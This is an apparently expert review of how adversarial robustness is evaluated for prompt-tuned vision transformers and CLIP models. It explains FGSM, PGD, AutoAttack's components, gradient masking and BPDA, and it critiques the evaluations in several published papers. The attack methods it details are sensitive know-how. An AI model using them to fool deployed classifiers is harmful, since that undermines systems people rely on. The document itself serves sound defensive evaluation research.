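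Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images with ε = 16/255, and found that much of FGSM's advantage comes from the size of its changes. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, while a multi-step attack with few small steps often ends with a smaller total change. Given enough steps, the multi-step attack transferred better than FGSM. FGSM's advantage in the prompt experiments could therefore depend on PGD's step size, which Eskandar and colleagues don't state. Their baselines had also trained on images from multi-step attacks on the unprompted transformer, which is another reason to expect them to handle such images better than FGSM's.

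The order of FGSM and PGD-10 is compatible with both explanations, but the other results are not. If the prompted classifier had masked its gradients, PGD through the prompt should have failed on many images that have adversarial versions. PGD reduced accuracy to 1.15%, so it could have failed in this way on at most 1.15% of the test images.

Results from RayS, a query attack, support the same conclusion. RayS uses no gradients, so it should beat PGD when gradients are masked. But PGD through the prompt, which uses the classifier's own gradient, was the stronger attack in both cases. Against the baseline with adversarial training, PGD left 3.04% accuracy and RayS left 5.06%. Against TRADES, PGD left 3.17% and RayS left 11.71%.

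A network that does mask its gradients shows the reverse pattern. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network trained against one-step attacks on ImageNet and found that its loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient was a poor guide to the loss further away. One-step attacks on the network itself caused a 26.6% error rate, while attack images made on four other networks caused between 35.2% and 36.3%. For the ordinary Inception v3, attacks on the network itself caused a 69.6% error rate, while transferred ones caused at most 43.8%. The prompt-tuned baselines resemble the ordinary network in that attacks through their own gradient did far more damage than attack images from elsewhere.

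The baselines' training also didn't reward gradient masking. The Inception network could reduce its training loss by weakening the attack, because the attack used that network's own gradient. To prevent this, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed adding attack images made on fixed, pre-trained models, which the network in training can't weaken. According to Eskandar and colleagues, the baselines' training attacks used the gradient of the frozen transformer, which the prompt can't influence either. Training on images from fixed models mainly defends against transfer attacks, and the baselines' 66% under AdaEA is consistent with this.

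Eskandar and colleagues support their diagnosis with a plot of the loss around a batch of images. For a prompt trained with ordinary adversarial training, the loss rises steeply in the direction PGD finds with the prompt but hardly rises in the direction PGD finds without the prompt. The linear example would produce a similar plot, even though its gradient is exact.

Their term fits in a looser sense, because the gradient of the bare transformer is useless for attacking the prompted one, and an evaluator who computes it will get a false sense of security. But the distinction matters because masked gradients require special techniques, such as replacing part of the defence with a simpler function when computing the gradient, and these baselines didn't. The "adaptive attack" that reduced them to about 1% was ordinary PGD on the complete classifier. Eskandar and colleagues write that PGD assumes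 full knowledge of the model's parameters and inference procedure, and PGD without the prompt doesn't meet that description.

The paper gives no result for FGSM through the prompt, which would complete the case for the wrong-function explanation. If that explanation is right, accuracy should be higher under FGSM than under PGD-10 when both attacks go through the prompt, as it is on models with usable gradients.

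### Whether anyone trains prompts this way

The collapse of the baselines shows that adversarial training fails when the training attack leaves out the prompt. It is weaker evidence about "existing methods", because the min-max formula for adversarial training already covers the complete classifier, including the prompt.

Earlier work on pixel prompts had followed the formula. Chen and colleagues defined their training loss in 2022, with v as the prompt and θ as the frozen model's weights, as

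max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x′ + v; y, θ)

The loss depends on x′ + v, so the inner attack is computed with the prompt included. For a single pattern shared by all images, they minimised a weighted sum of this loss and the loss on clean images. Eskandar and colleagues cite this work but exclude it because it was not designed for transformers and its number of trained values grows with the number of classes. That growth occurs in the version with one prompt per class, not in the version with a shared pattern. Li and colleagues followed the same formula for text prompts.

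Robustness Tokens and AdvPT, however, both trained on attacks generated without the module. The baselines therefore represent an error that some methods made, though not all. The error is easy to make in code, since a training script may call the original model to generate attacks and the prompted model to compute the loss.

ADAPT, the method that Eskandar and colleagues propose, puts the prompt into the training attack. PGD through the prompt produces an attacked image x′, and training minimises

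L(F(x), y) + λ·L_adv

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and λ sets the weight of the second. L_adv is either the classification loss on x′ or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for x′ and x. The first version has the same form as Chen and colleagues' loss for a shared pixel prompt, apart from the position of the weight. The second is close to TRADES applied to the complete prompted classifier, except that the attack here maximises the classification loss instead of the divergence.

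A baseline that used ordinary adversarial training or TRADES with the correct inner attack would thus be nearly the same method as ADAPT. The paper's comparison measures the effect of correcting the inner attack. It doesn't show that ADAPT is better than established defences applied properly to prompts.

### What the corrected training achieves

On CIFAR-10, the correction raises accuracy under PGD-10 from about 3% to about 40%. All attacks in the following table take the gradient through the prompt if the model has one. MART is a variant of TRADES that puts more weight on images the model gets wrong, and NFGSM trains against a one-step attack that starts from strong random noise. The CW attack uses PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss. Each prompt-tuned model has 820,000 trainable parameters.

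| Method | Trained parts | Clean | PGD-10 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Prompts, patch embedding | 94.84% | 3.04% | 0.67% | 1.70% |
| TRADES | Prompts, patch embedding | 92.64% | 3.17% | 1.85% | 4.20% |
| MART | Prompts, patch embedding | 52.28% | 12.10% | 9.62% | 15.25% |
| NFGSM | Prompts, patch embedding | 77.95% | 0.10% | 0.60% | 2.03% |
| ADAPT, classification loss | Prompts, patch embedding | 79.05% | 38.27% | 35.94% | 19.90% |
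| ADAPT, divergence | Prompts, patch embedding | 68.43% | 40.21% | 35.90% | 18.05% |
| Adversarial training | Whole model | 82.42% | 53.41% | 46.67% | 34.77% |
| TRADES | Whole model | 84.02% | 54.19% | 47.45% | 36.48% |

The "competitive" robust accuracy of about 40% in the paper's abstract was measured under PGD-10, and AutoAttack cuts it roughly in half. With the classification loss, ADAPT has 72% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training under PGD-10, but only 57% under AutoAttack. RayS left the two versions of ADAPT with robust accuracies of 43.05% and 40.09%, so it was not meaningfully stronger than PGD-10. AdaEA left them with 58.21% and 52.06%.

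Much of the gain also comes from weights that belong to the backbone. In the best models the patch embedding accounts for about 590,000 of the 820,000 trained values, so the backbone is not completely frozen. Eskandar and colleagues tested the parts separately, using PGD-10 and the version with the classification loss:

| Trained parts, besides the head | Trained values | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
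| Input prompts | 19,000 | 44.72% | 15.24% |
| Prompts in every layer | 230,000 | 67.45% | 26.75% |
| Input prompts, patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80% | 29.44% |
| Prompts in every layer, patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% |

Input prompts alone reached 15.24%, close to the 16.9% that Chen and colleagues got from a shared pixel prompt on a different network. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that an input prompt only changes the input to a vulnerable feature extractor, whereas prompts in later layers change the extractor itself. To rule out the number of parameters as the cause, they kept the total at 96 prompt tokens and varied the number of layers that held them. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 18.34% with all 96 at the input, 24.83% with four layers, 25.68% with 12 tokens in each of the first eight layers, and 25.17% with eight tokens in each of the twelve layers. The position of the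 tokens therefore matters, although using four layers gave most of the benefit.

Backbone size made less difference. On a smaller and a larger transformer, ADAPT reached 34% to 41% under PGD-10, while TRADES without the prompt in its training attack stayed below 4%. Eskandar and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for those models or for the separate parts.

Prompt tuning with ADAPT also took longer than adversarial training on the whole model, at 18 hours for 20 passes through the data compared with 11 hours for 40 passes.

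### AutoAttack results that are higher than PGD results

A model should rarely be more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks is a longer and better-tuned version of PGD. But on CIFAR-10, MART has 15.25% accuracy under AutoAttack and 12.10% under PGD-10, and TRADES and NFGSM with prompts show the same reversal. MART and NFGSM also show it on the paper's other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). In total, the reversal appears in seven of the twenty models in the three comparisons.

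The reversals change the ranking of the methods. On Imagenette, the two versions of ADAPT scored 31.34% and 37.61% under PGD-10, compared with 17.35% for MART. Under AutoAttack, they scored 13.81% and 10.96%, while MART scored 19.36%, which was also higher than the 16.33% scored by a fully trained model with TRADES. MART also beat both versions of ADAPT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, scoring 8.50% compared with their 7.92% and 5.94%.

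Eskandar and colleagues don't explain these results. Their appendix covers other model sizes and training times, and they state neither ε nor the number of images they used for AutoAttack. AutoAttack is slow, so they may have tested it on fewer images, which could explain a gap of a few points but hardly the NFGSM result on CIFAR-10. If PGD-10 leaves 0.1% of images correctly classified, an attack at least as strong should leave about one in a random sample of 1,000, whereas 2.03% would be about twenty.

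A more likely cause is that the two attacks used different settings, perhaps different budgets or preprocessing. This could also explain why AutoAttack is so much stronger than PGD-10 on the ADAPT models and weaker on others. AutoAttack probably didn't leave out the prompt, since the baselines would then have scored far above 4%.

If all the attacks used the same images and the same ε, the lowest result in each row is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that bound would be 9.62% for MART (the CW result) and 19.90% for ADAPT. To check this, an evaluator can run PGD-10 and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images through the same function F and list every image that PGD-10 breaks and AutoAttack doesn't. A long list would suggest an error in the AutoAttack run, while an empty one would mean that the published figures came from different images or settings.

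## Running AutoAttack in full and reading its parts

ADAPT lost about half of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Eskandar and colleagues replaced PGD-10 with AutoAttack. To interpret this drop, an evaluator has to know which of AutoAttack's four attacks caused it. Croce and Hein assembled the four in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because many papers overestimated robustness by using badly tuned attacks. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

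### APGD and its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few steps, so running many steps doesn't show that the attack is strong.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint.
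2. The step was not halved at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement. If z is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce, and "clip" returns an image to the allowed budget, then

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

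In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the loss rises in only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), the attack halves its step size from 2ε to ε. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, it ends at ε/128. The long first interval lets the attack search the whole allowed region, and the shorter ones let it refine the best image it has found.

### The DLR loss

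The first version, APGD-CE, maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. If the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, its gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this just by multiplying all its logits by a large number, which doesn't change any of its decisions.

Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z_y be the logit of the correct class, and let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on be all the logits from largest to smallest. Then

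DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

DLR is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. DLR is then −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the defender multiplies every logit by 100, DLR is still −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5, but the cross-entropy loss falls from about 0.15 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

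AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator had to change because the original one fails when t is the third-ranked class. In the example, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 for any logits in the same order, so its gradient would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and changes to the logits can raise it.

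The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it produced lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, in one case 35.93% instead of 48.41%.

The loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's tests. The most successful fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84% across 43 models. APGD, which adapts its step size, left 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR.

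### FAB, Square and counting by image

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, and succeeds if that change is within ε. AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB, which tries nine target classes with 100 steps each. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat.

The fourth attack, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, queries the classifier for its scores, and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

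AutoAttack combines the results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 6 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8. Separately they leave 40% and 50% accuracy, but together they leave 20%, because only images 9 and 10 survive both. Reporting the stronger attack's 40% would overstate robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models show how differently the attacks can perform. The budget is 8/255 for the first and third models and almost the same, 0.031, for the others.

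| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

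On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and Square is weaker, as expected when gradients are usable. The level-set model looks robust only under cross-entropy, because the gradient of that loss is zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

The k-winners-take-all network is discontinuous, so its gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. FAB found none, and Square was the strongest attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, so even the full AutoAttack result of 18.50% was probably about ten points too high.

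Targeted APGD was the most reliable single attack. On every model, it was less than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas the largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD-CE. It is less clear how much each part adds on newer models. Melis, Scionis and colleagues call the individual contributions "insufficiently explored" in *Less Is More*.

A table like this requires a separate run of each attack on all the images. In an ordinary run, AutoAttack saves time by giving each attack only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A log entry showing that Square broke nothing therefore applies only to the images that survived the other three attacks.

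### The cost of an image that survives

This order makes fragile models cheap to test and robust ones expensive. An image that survives everything goes through every step, target and query:

| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 × 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 steps | at least 900 | at least 900 |
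| Square | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | at least 6,900 | at least 1,900 |

PGD-10 needs ten forward and ten backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, AutoAttack takes about 350 times as much compute as PGD-10 on such an image. One run each of APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR would take less than 6% of the compute needed for the full set of attacks, so stopping there is very tempting.

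### Datasets with few classes

The two DLR formulas also limit where AutoAttack can run unchanged. The untargeted formula requires at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit, and the targeted one requires four because it uses the fourth-largest. With four to nine classes, both losses are defined, but there are fewer than the nine wrong classes that AutoAttack targets by default.

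According to AutoAttack's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, all the hyperparameters are fixed so that nobody needs to tune them for a new classifier. But if a dataset has fewer than ten classes, the evaluator has to reduce the number of targets to the number of wrong classes. For three classes, untargeted DLR can replace the targeted version.

For two classes, the difference between the wrong logit and the correct one is a good substitute. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(z_wrong − z_y)), which increases with this difference, so both losses have the same gradient signs in exact arithmetic. But unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, the gradient of the difference doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident. A paper that makes any of these changes should list them beside the result.

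CIFAR-10, Imagenette and the satellite-image dataset EuroSAT have exactly ten classes, so they avoid the problem. On ImageNet, however, the targeted attacks try only nine of the 999 wrong classes.

### A partial run on Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting

A paper can report "AutoAttack" results without having run all four attacks. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two small networks to a frozen CLIP. One turns the class descriptions into prompt tokens for the image encoder, and the other uses the image's features to adjust the text prompt. The classifier does this for 32 random variations of each image and combines the predictions.

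Their AutoAttack evaluation uses only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, which they say keeps the computation manageable. Running time is a real obstacle. They report that classifying one image takes 0.227 seconds with 32 variations, so 6,900 forward passes per image would take about 26 minutes if run one after another. But they found that eight variations gave almost the same robust accuracy at 0.092 seconds per image. At that speed, the forward passes for 200 surviving images would take about 35 hours, so a full run on a small sample was possible.

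The two attacks can detect some failures of ordinary PGD but not others. Liu and colleagues don't mention targets, so the DLR attack was presumably untargeted.

| Why PGD might fail | Can APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR detect it? |
|---|---|
| The step size is unsuitable | Usually, because APGD adjusts it |
| Large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish | Yes, through DLR |
| The attack pursues one wrong class when another is easier to reach | Often not, because this needs targeted runs |
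| Gradients are misleading under any loss | No, because this needs Square or another attack without gradients |
| Gradients change with random draws | Only if the attack averages over many draws |

The last point matters here because the 32 variations are random. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can stop them from fooling the model. They kept Square but averaged its loss over 20 forward passes. Liu and colleagues don't mention averaging in their AutoAttack test, though they did use it in a separate PGD-100 test.

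That separate test shows that the AutoAttack accuracies are too high. On DTD, a dataset of textures, the AutoAttack run (APGD-CE and APGD-DLR) reduced accuracy to 38.95% at ε = 1/255 and 31.86% at 4/255. PGD-100, averaging over only four draws, reduced it to 28.72% at 1/255, which is lower than AutoAttack reached with perturbations four times as large.

This comparison assumes that both tests used the same model. Liu and colleagues say the model in the AutoAttack test was trained on 16 images per class and the one in the averaging test on ImageNet. But the clean accuracies in the AutoAttack test match those of their ImageNet-trained models to two decimal places, for all five methods and both datasets, so their description of the model in that test is probably wrong. They also report the same 38.95% under PGD-10, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

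The averaging test also casts doubt on the paper's main results. For models trained on 16 images per class, Liu and colleagues report 57.57% on DTD and 92.01% on Caltech101 under PGD-100 at 1/255. In the averaging test, models with the same description, attacked with the same budget and number of steps, scored much lower:

| | DTD | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 57.57% | 92.01% |
| One random draw per step | 22.93% | 68.64% |
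| Average of four draws per step | 19.28% | 60.37% |
| FAP, main result | 31.33% | 67.33% |

FAP is an earlier method that learns prompts for both of CLIP's encoders from a few images per class. It has no random component, so averaging wouldn't make PGD any stronger against it. So if the models are the same, FAP is more robust than the new method on both datasets, but the paper's main comparison shows the new method far ahead. Liu and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the main attack was optimised against one fixed set of random variations and the classifier then drew new ones.

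They also found that eight restarts of PGD reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on Oxford Pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. Some of this fall may be luck, because if each restart is tested with new random variations, an image gets eight chances to be misclassified even if the attack adds nothing. Croce and Hein reduced this problem by testing each adversarial image five times, choosing for each original image the attack that succeeded most often, and reporting the average accuracy.

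### Adversarial Prompt Distillation

*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also learns prompts for both encoders. A second CLIP model, the teacher, receives only clean images, and the defended model learns to match the teacher's predictions when given attacked versions of those images. Neither model was adversarially trained beforehand.

Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the ViT-B/16 version with ε = 1/255 and report that every method lost significantly more accuracy than under PGD-100. Their method still beat FAP on ten of eleven datasets, by an average of 3.42 points, while prompts for the text encoder alone had almost no robustness. The last result agrees with that for AdvPT, whose robustness collapsed once the attacker had its prompt.

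But they show the individual results only in a bar chart and don't state which attacks they ran or on how many images. The results are therefore better evidence for the ranking than for any particular robust accuracy. Under PGD-100, the averages were 48.38% for their method, 45.25% for FAP, 39.72% for prompts in the image encoder alone and 3.86% for text prompts alone.

Those PGD figures are probably too high for every method, because the attack's step size was also 1/255, as large as the whole budget. With that step size, PGD that starts from the clean image can only leave each pixel value unchanged or move it to one of its two limits, even after 100 steps. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD most often worked best with a step of ε/4. APGD can make finer changes, which could account for some of the accuracy lost under AutoAttack.

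### FAP's fall from 23.3% to 2.2%

In the NAP-Tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues tested FAP on CLIP ViT-B/16 at ε = 1/255. Its average accuracy over eleven datasets was 23.3% under PGD-100 but only 2.2% under AutoAttack. AdvPT-V, which learns prompts for the image encoder only, fell much less, from 20.4% to 17.9%. These printed averages don't quite match the per-dataset results, which average 25.6% and 2.1% for FAP and 21.0% and 16.4% for AdvPT-V, but FAP still falls much more.

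| Dataset | FAP, PGD-100 | FAP, AutoAttack | AdvPT-V, PGD-100 | AdvPT-V, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 62.4% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 55.3% |
| Flowers | 51.7% | 1.1% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 1.6% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| EuroSAT | 0.0% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 2.2% |

An evaluator who used only PGD would have ranked FAP above AdvPT-V. On Caltech101, the two methods differ by less than a point under PGD and by 54 points under AutoAttack.

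AdvPT-V's results make it unlikely that Zhang and colleagues accidentally used a much larger budget throughout the AutoAttack test, since that would have hurt both AdvPT-V and FAP. An error could still have affected only FAP. On EuroSAT, FAP did better under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, the same kind of reversal as in Eskandar and colleagues' results.

Liu and colleagues' results for FAP add to the doubt. On Oxford Pets at 1/255, their FAP model kept 43.85% accuracy under PGD-10 and 30.19% under APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. Zhang and colleagues report 40.0% under PGD-100 and 1.5% under AutoAttack for the ViT-B/32 version, apparently the one Liu and colleagues used. The two papers trained FAP on different data, but their PGD results differ by only about 4 points, compared with about 29 points between the APGD and AutoAttack results. The attacks Liu and colleagues left out could explain the larger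 gap, since targeted APGD, FAB and Square might have broken most of the images that survived the two untargeted attacks.

Running the four attacks separately on one FAP model would narrow down the cause:

- If APGD-CE alone leaves about 2%, the original PGD was badly tuned, or the two tests attacked different functions.
- If APGD-CE leaves about 20% and targeted APGD leaves about 2%, cross-entropy was a poor loss for this model, or the untargeted attack pursued the wrong classes.
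- If only Square reaches about 2%, the gradients are misleading and the model needs further tests for gradient masking.

If AutoAttack's images stay within ε and the deployed classifier misclassifies them, FAP's robust accuracy in this test is at most 2.2%, whatever caused the fall. Saving those images and running them through the classifier again would show whether the fall is real.

### When to go beyond AutoAttack

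RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, excludes classifiers that have zero gradient with respect to the image, have random components, or run an optimisation loop for each test image. These features can make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness, so a robustness claim for such a classifier needs an adaptive attack. The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks on the models they accept, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

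In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for cases where the attack is unsuitable, but evaluators can overlook the warnings. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a frozen classifier with a trained front end that resisted AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The paper calls the warning for randomised defences "easy-to-miss". The researchers had run AutoAttack on a randomised defence without realising that the attack could fail.

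An ordinary prompt, adapter or LoRA update is fixed after training and has no random component, so standard AutoAttack is a suitable first test. RobustBench's rules exclude Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting because it uses random image variations, and they exclude methods that tune a prompt for each test image because these methods run an optimization loop during inference.

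## Testing for gradient masking

An attack can use the gradient of the whole deployed classifier and still fail, because the gradient doesn't lead to the adversarial images that exist. Athalye and colleagues trace this to non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, random choices that change the gradient between calls, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An ordinary network with none of these features can also learn to mask its gradients, and a small module on a frozen backbone is enough to cause this.

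### A front end that hid the backbone's weakness

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa placed a small convolutional denoising network in front of a frozen classifier. This front end outputs an image of the same size as its input. A skip connection carries the input past the convolutions, so the network only has to learn a correction to it. They trained the front end with ordinary adversarial training, but used a tiny learning rate on the order of 10⁻⁶ and at most one pass through the data.

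The tests used 500 random images from each CIFAR dataset with ε = 8/255, and 200 from ImageNet with ε = 4/255. The ranges below are 99% confidence intervals, omitted where an attack succeeded on every image. PGD took 50 steps from each of five starting points. The last column uses BPDA, which here runs the front end in the forward pass but ignores it when computing the gradient.

| Backbone behind the front end | Clean | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square | BPDA |
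|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97 ± 2% | 96 ± 2% | 85 ± 4% | 1 ± 2% | 0 ± 1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 ± 3% | 88 ± 4% | 75 ± 5% | 1 ± 1% | 0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 84 ± 5% | 80 ± 5% | 59 ± 6% | 3 ± 2% | 1 ± 1% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82 ± 8% | 79 ± 8% | 48 ± 9% | 21 ± 8% | 0% |

An evaluator who relied on PGD would report 96% robust accuracy for the first model, which has almost none. The attack through the module fails on this model, while the attack that ignores the module succeeds. Eskandar and colleagues found the reverse with their prompt-tuned baselines, which resisted PGD run without the prompt but not PGD run through it. An evaluator therefore needs to run both attacks.

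Boytsov and colleagues report that their recipe worked every time on all three datasets and several kinds of backbone, but they don't establish how the front end learned to mask its gradients. The training attack ran through the front end, which may have learned to weaken it, like the Inception v3 network trained against one-step attacks. Methods such as ADAPT are right to include the module in the training attack, but their modules could learn to weaken the attack in the same way.

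### Six tests and their cost

The tests below are for code that has already passed the checks on logits and slopes, because many coding errors produce the same warning signs as masking.

| Test | Typical passes per image | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM against PGD-10 | 11 forward, 11 backward | FGSM leaves lower accuracy than PGD |
| PGD-100 with five restarts | 500 forward, 500 backward | Accuracy keeps falling as steps or restarts increase |
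| PGD-100 at eight values of ε, up to 1 | 800 forward, 800 backward | Accuracy falls slowly or never reaches zero |
| Square | 5,000 forward | Square breaks images that the gradient attacks miss |
| PGD-100 on the bare backbone | 100 forward, 100 backward | The transferred images do more damage than the end-to-end attack |
| PGD-100 with BPDA | 100 forward, 100 backward | The approximate gradient does more damage than the exact one |

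The last two need little computation but more thought, since the evaluator has to decide what can stand in for the module.

If FGSM, which takes one step, does more damage than PGD, which takes many, PGD is probably stuck at a poor local maximum. Before attributing the result to the model, an evaluator should check that PGD attacked the right function and that its steps could add up to ε. Ten steps of ε/20, for example, move a pixel by at most ε/2. The attack code may also contain an error. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of one defence, this error affected 33% of the images. PGD is expected to do more damage than FGSM, but this result is only weak evidence that the gradients are usable, because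 masking can defeat both attacks and still leave PGD slightly ahead.

If accuracy keeps falling as the attack is given more steps and restarts, the shorter attack hadn't converged. The cause can be a rough loss surface or just too few steps. Pintor and colleagues re-ran an ensemble defence that its inventors had tested with ten steps of PGD, and 100 steps were enough to cut its accuracy from 48% to 0%. Accuracy that stays level doesn't rule out masking, because extra steps achieve nothing if the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. The front end on CIFAR-10, for example, lost almost no accuracy under 250 steps per image.

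Testing with larger perturbation budgets can reveal gradient masking. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey. A deterministic classifier gives that image one label, so its true robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class dataset can't exceed 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. If measured robust accuracy is higher than these limits, the attack missed adversarial images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting attack success against ε and increasing ε until the attack succeeds on every image.

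The front-end models fail this test. Their accuracy fell much more slowly than that of models with conventional adversarial training, and it was still above zero at ε = 1. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a similar failure on a ResNet-20, where an iterative attack with the cross-entropy loss left 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255. A model can also fail without gradient masking if the attack's step size stays fixed while ε grows. PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 can't move a pixel by more than 20/255, so accuracy stops falling beyond that point for any model.

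An attack's failure at large ε also doesn't show how much it missed at the claimed ε. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on ten images for each of six published robust models. The attacks failed on between two and ten images per model, and the paper calls all six evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try other attacks, but they don't show that the accuracy reported at 8/255 is badly wrong. An accuracy curve that falls to zero as ε grows shows only that the attack works when adversarial images are plentiful. The attack may still miss rare ones at 8/255.

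### Attacks without gradients

If Square breaks images that PGD and APGD miss, the gradient attacks are failing. Masking is the likely reason once the evaluator has ruled out a wrong function, an unsuitable loss and too few steps. Boytsov and colleagues also tried a version of PGD that estimates each gradient from small changes to groups of pixels. On the ViT with a front end on CIFAR-10, it left 10 ± 3% accuracy, compared with 96% for ordinary PGD. On a ResNet-18 adversarially trained without a front end, the exact gradient gave the stronger attack, as is normal. It left 42% accuracy on 2,000 images, compared with 53% for the estimated gradient, both to within two points.

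A weak black-box attack is poor evidence that a model has no gradient masking. On ImageNet, an undefended ViT had 0% accuracy under PGD, but 18 ± 8% under Square and 60 ± 9% under the estimated-gradient attack. Since the last attack failed on more than half the images even without a defence, its failure against a defended model wouldn't rule out masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) nevertheless relies on this kind of evidence. It tests several models with SPSA, which estimates each gradient from 16 or 32 random changes to the image. SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of them, "hence confirming there is no gradient masking". Poor gradient estimates would explain the result equally well. Running SPSA on the bare backbone, which is already known to be vulnerable, would show how strong the attack is.

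Some evaluators instead check that the computed gradient matches the measured slope of the loss. This finds broken code, but a correct gradient can still be useless because it describes the loss only over a tiny distance. Boytsov and colleagues traced gradients on 500 images per dataset and found no obvious fault in the gradients of models with the front end. None was infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% of the values were below 0.01 in magnitude, as in models without the front end.

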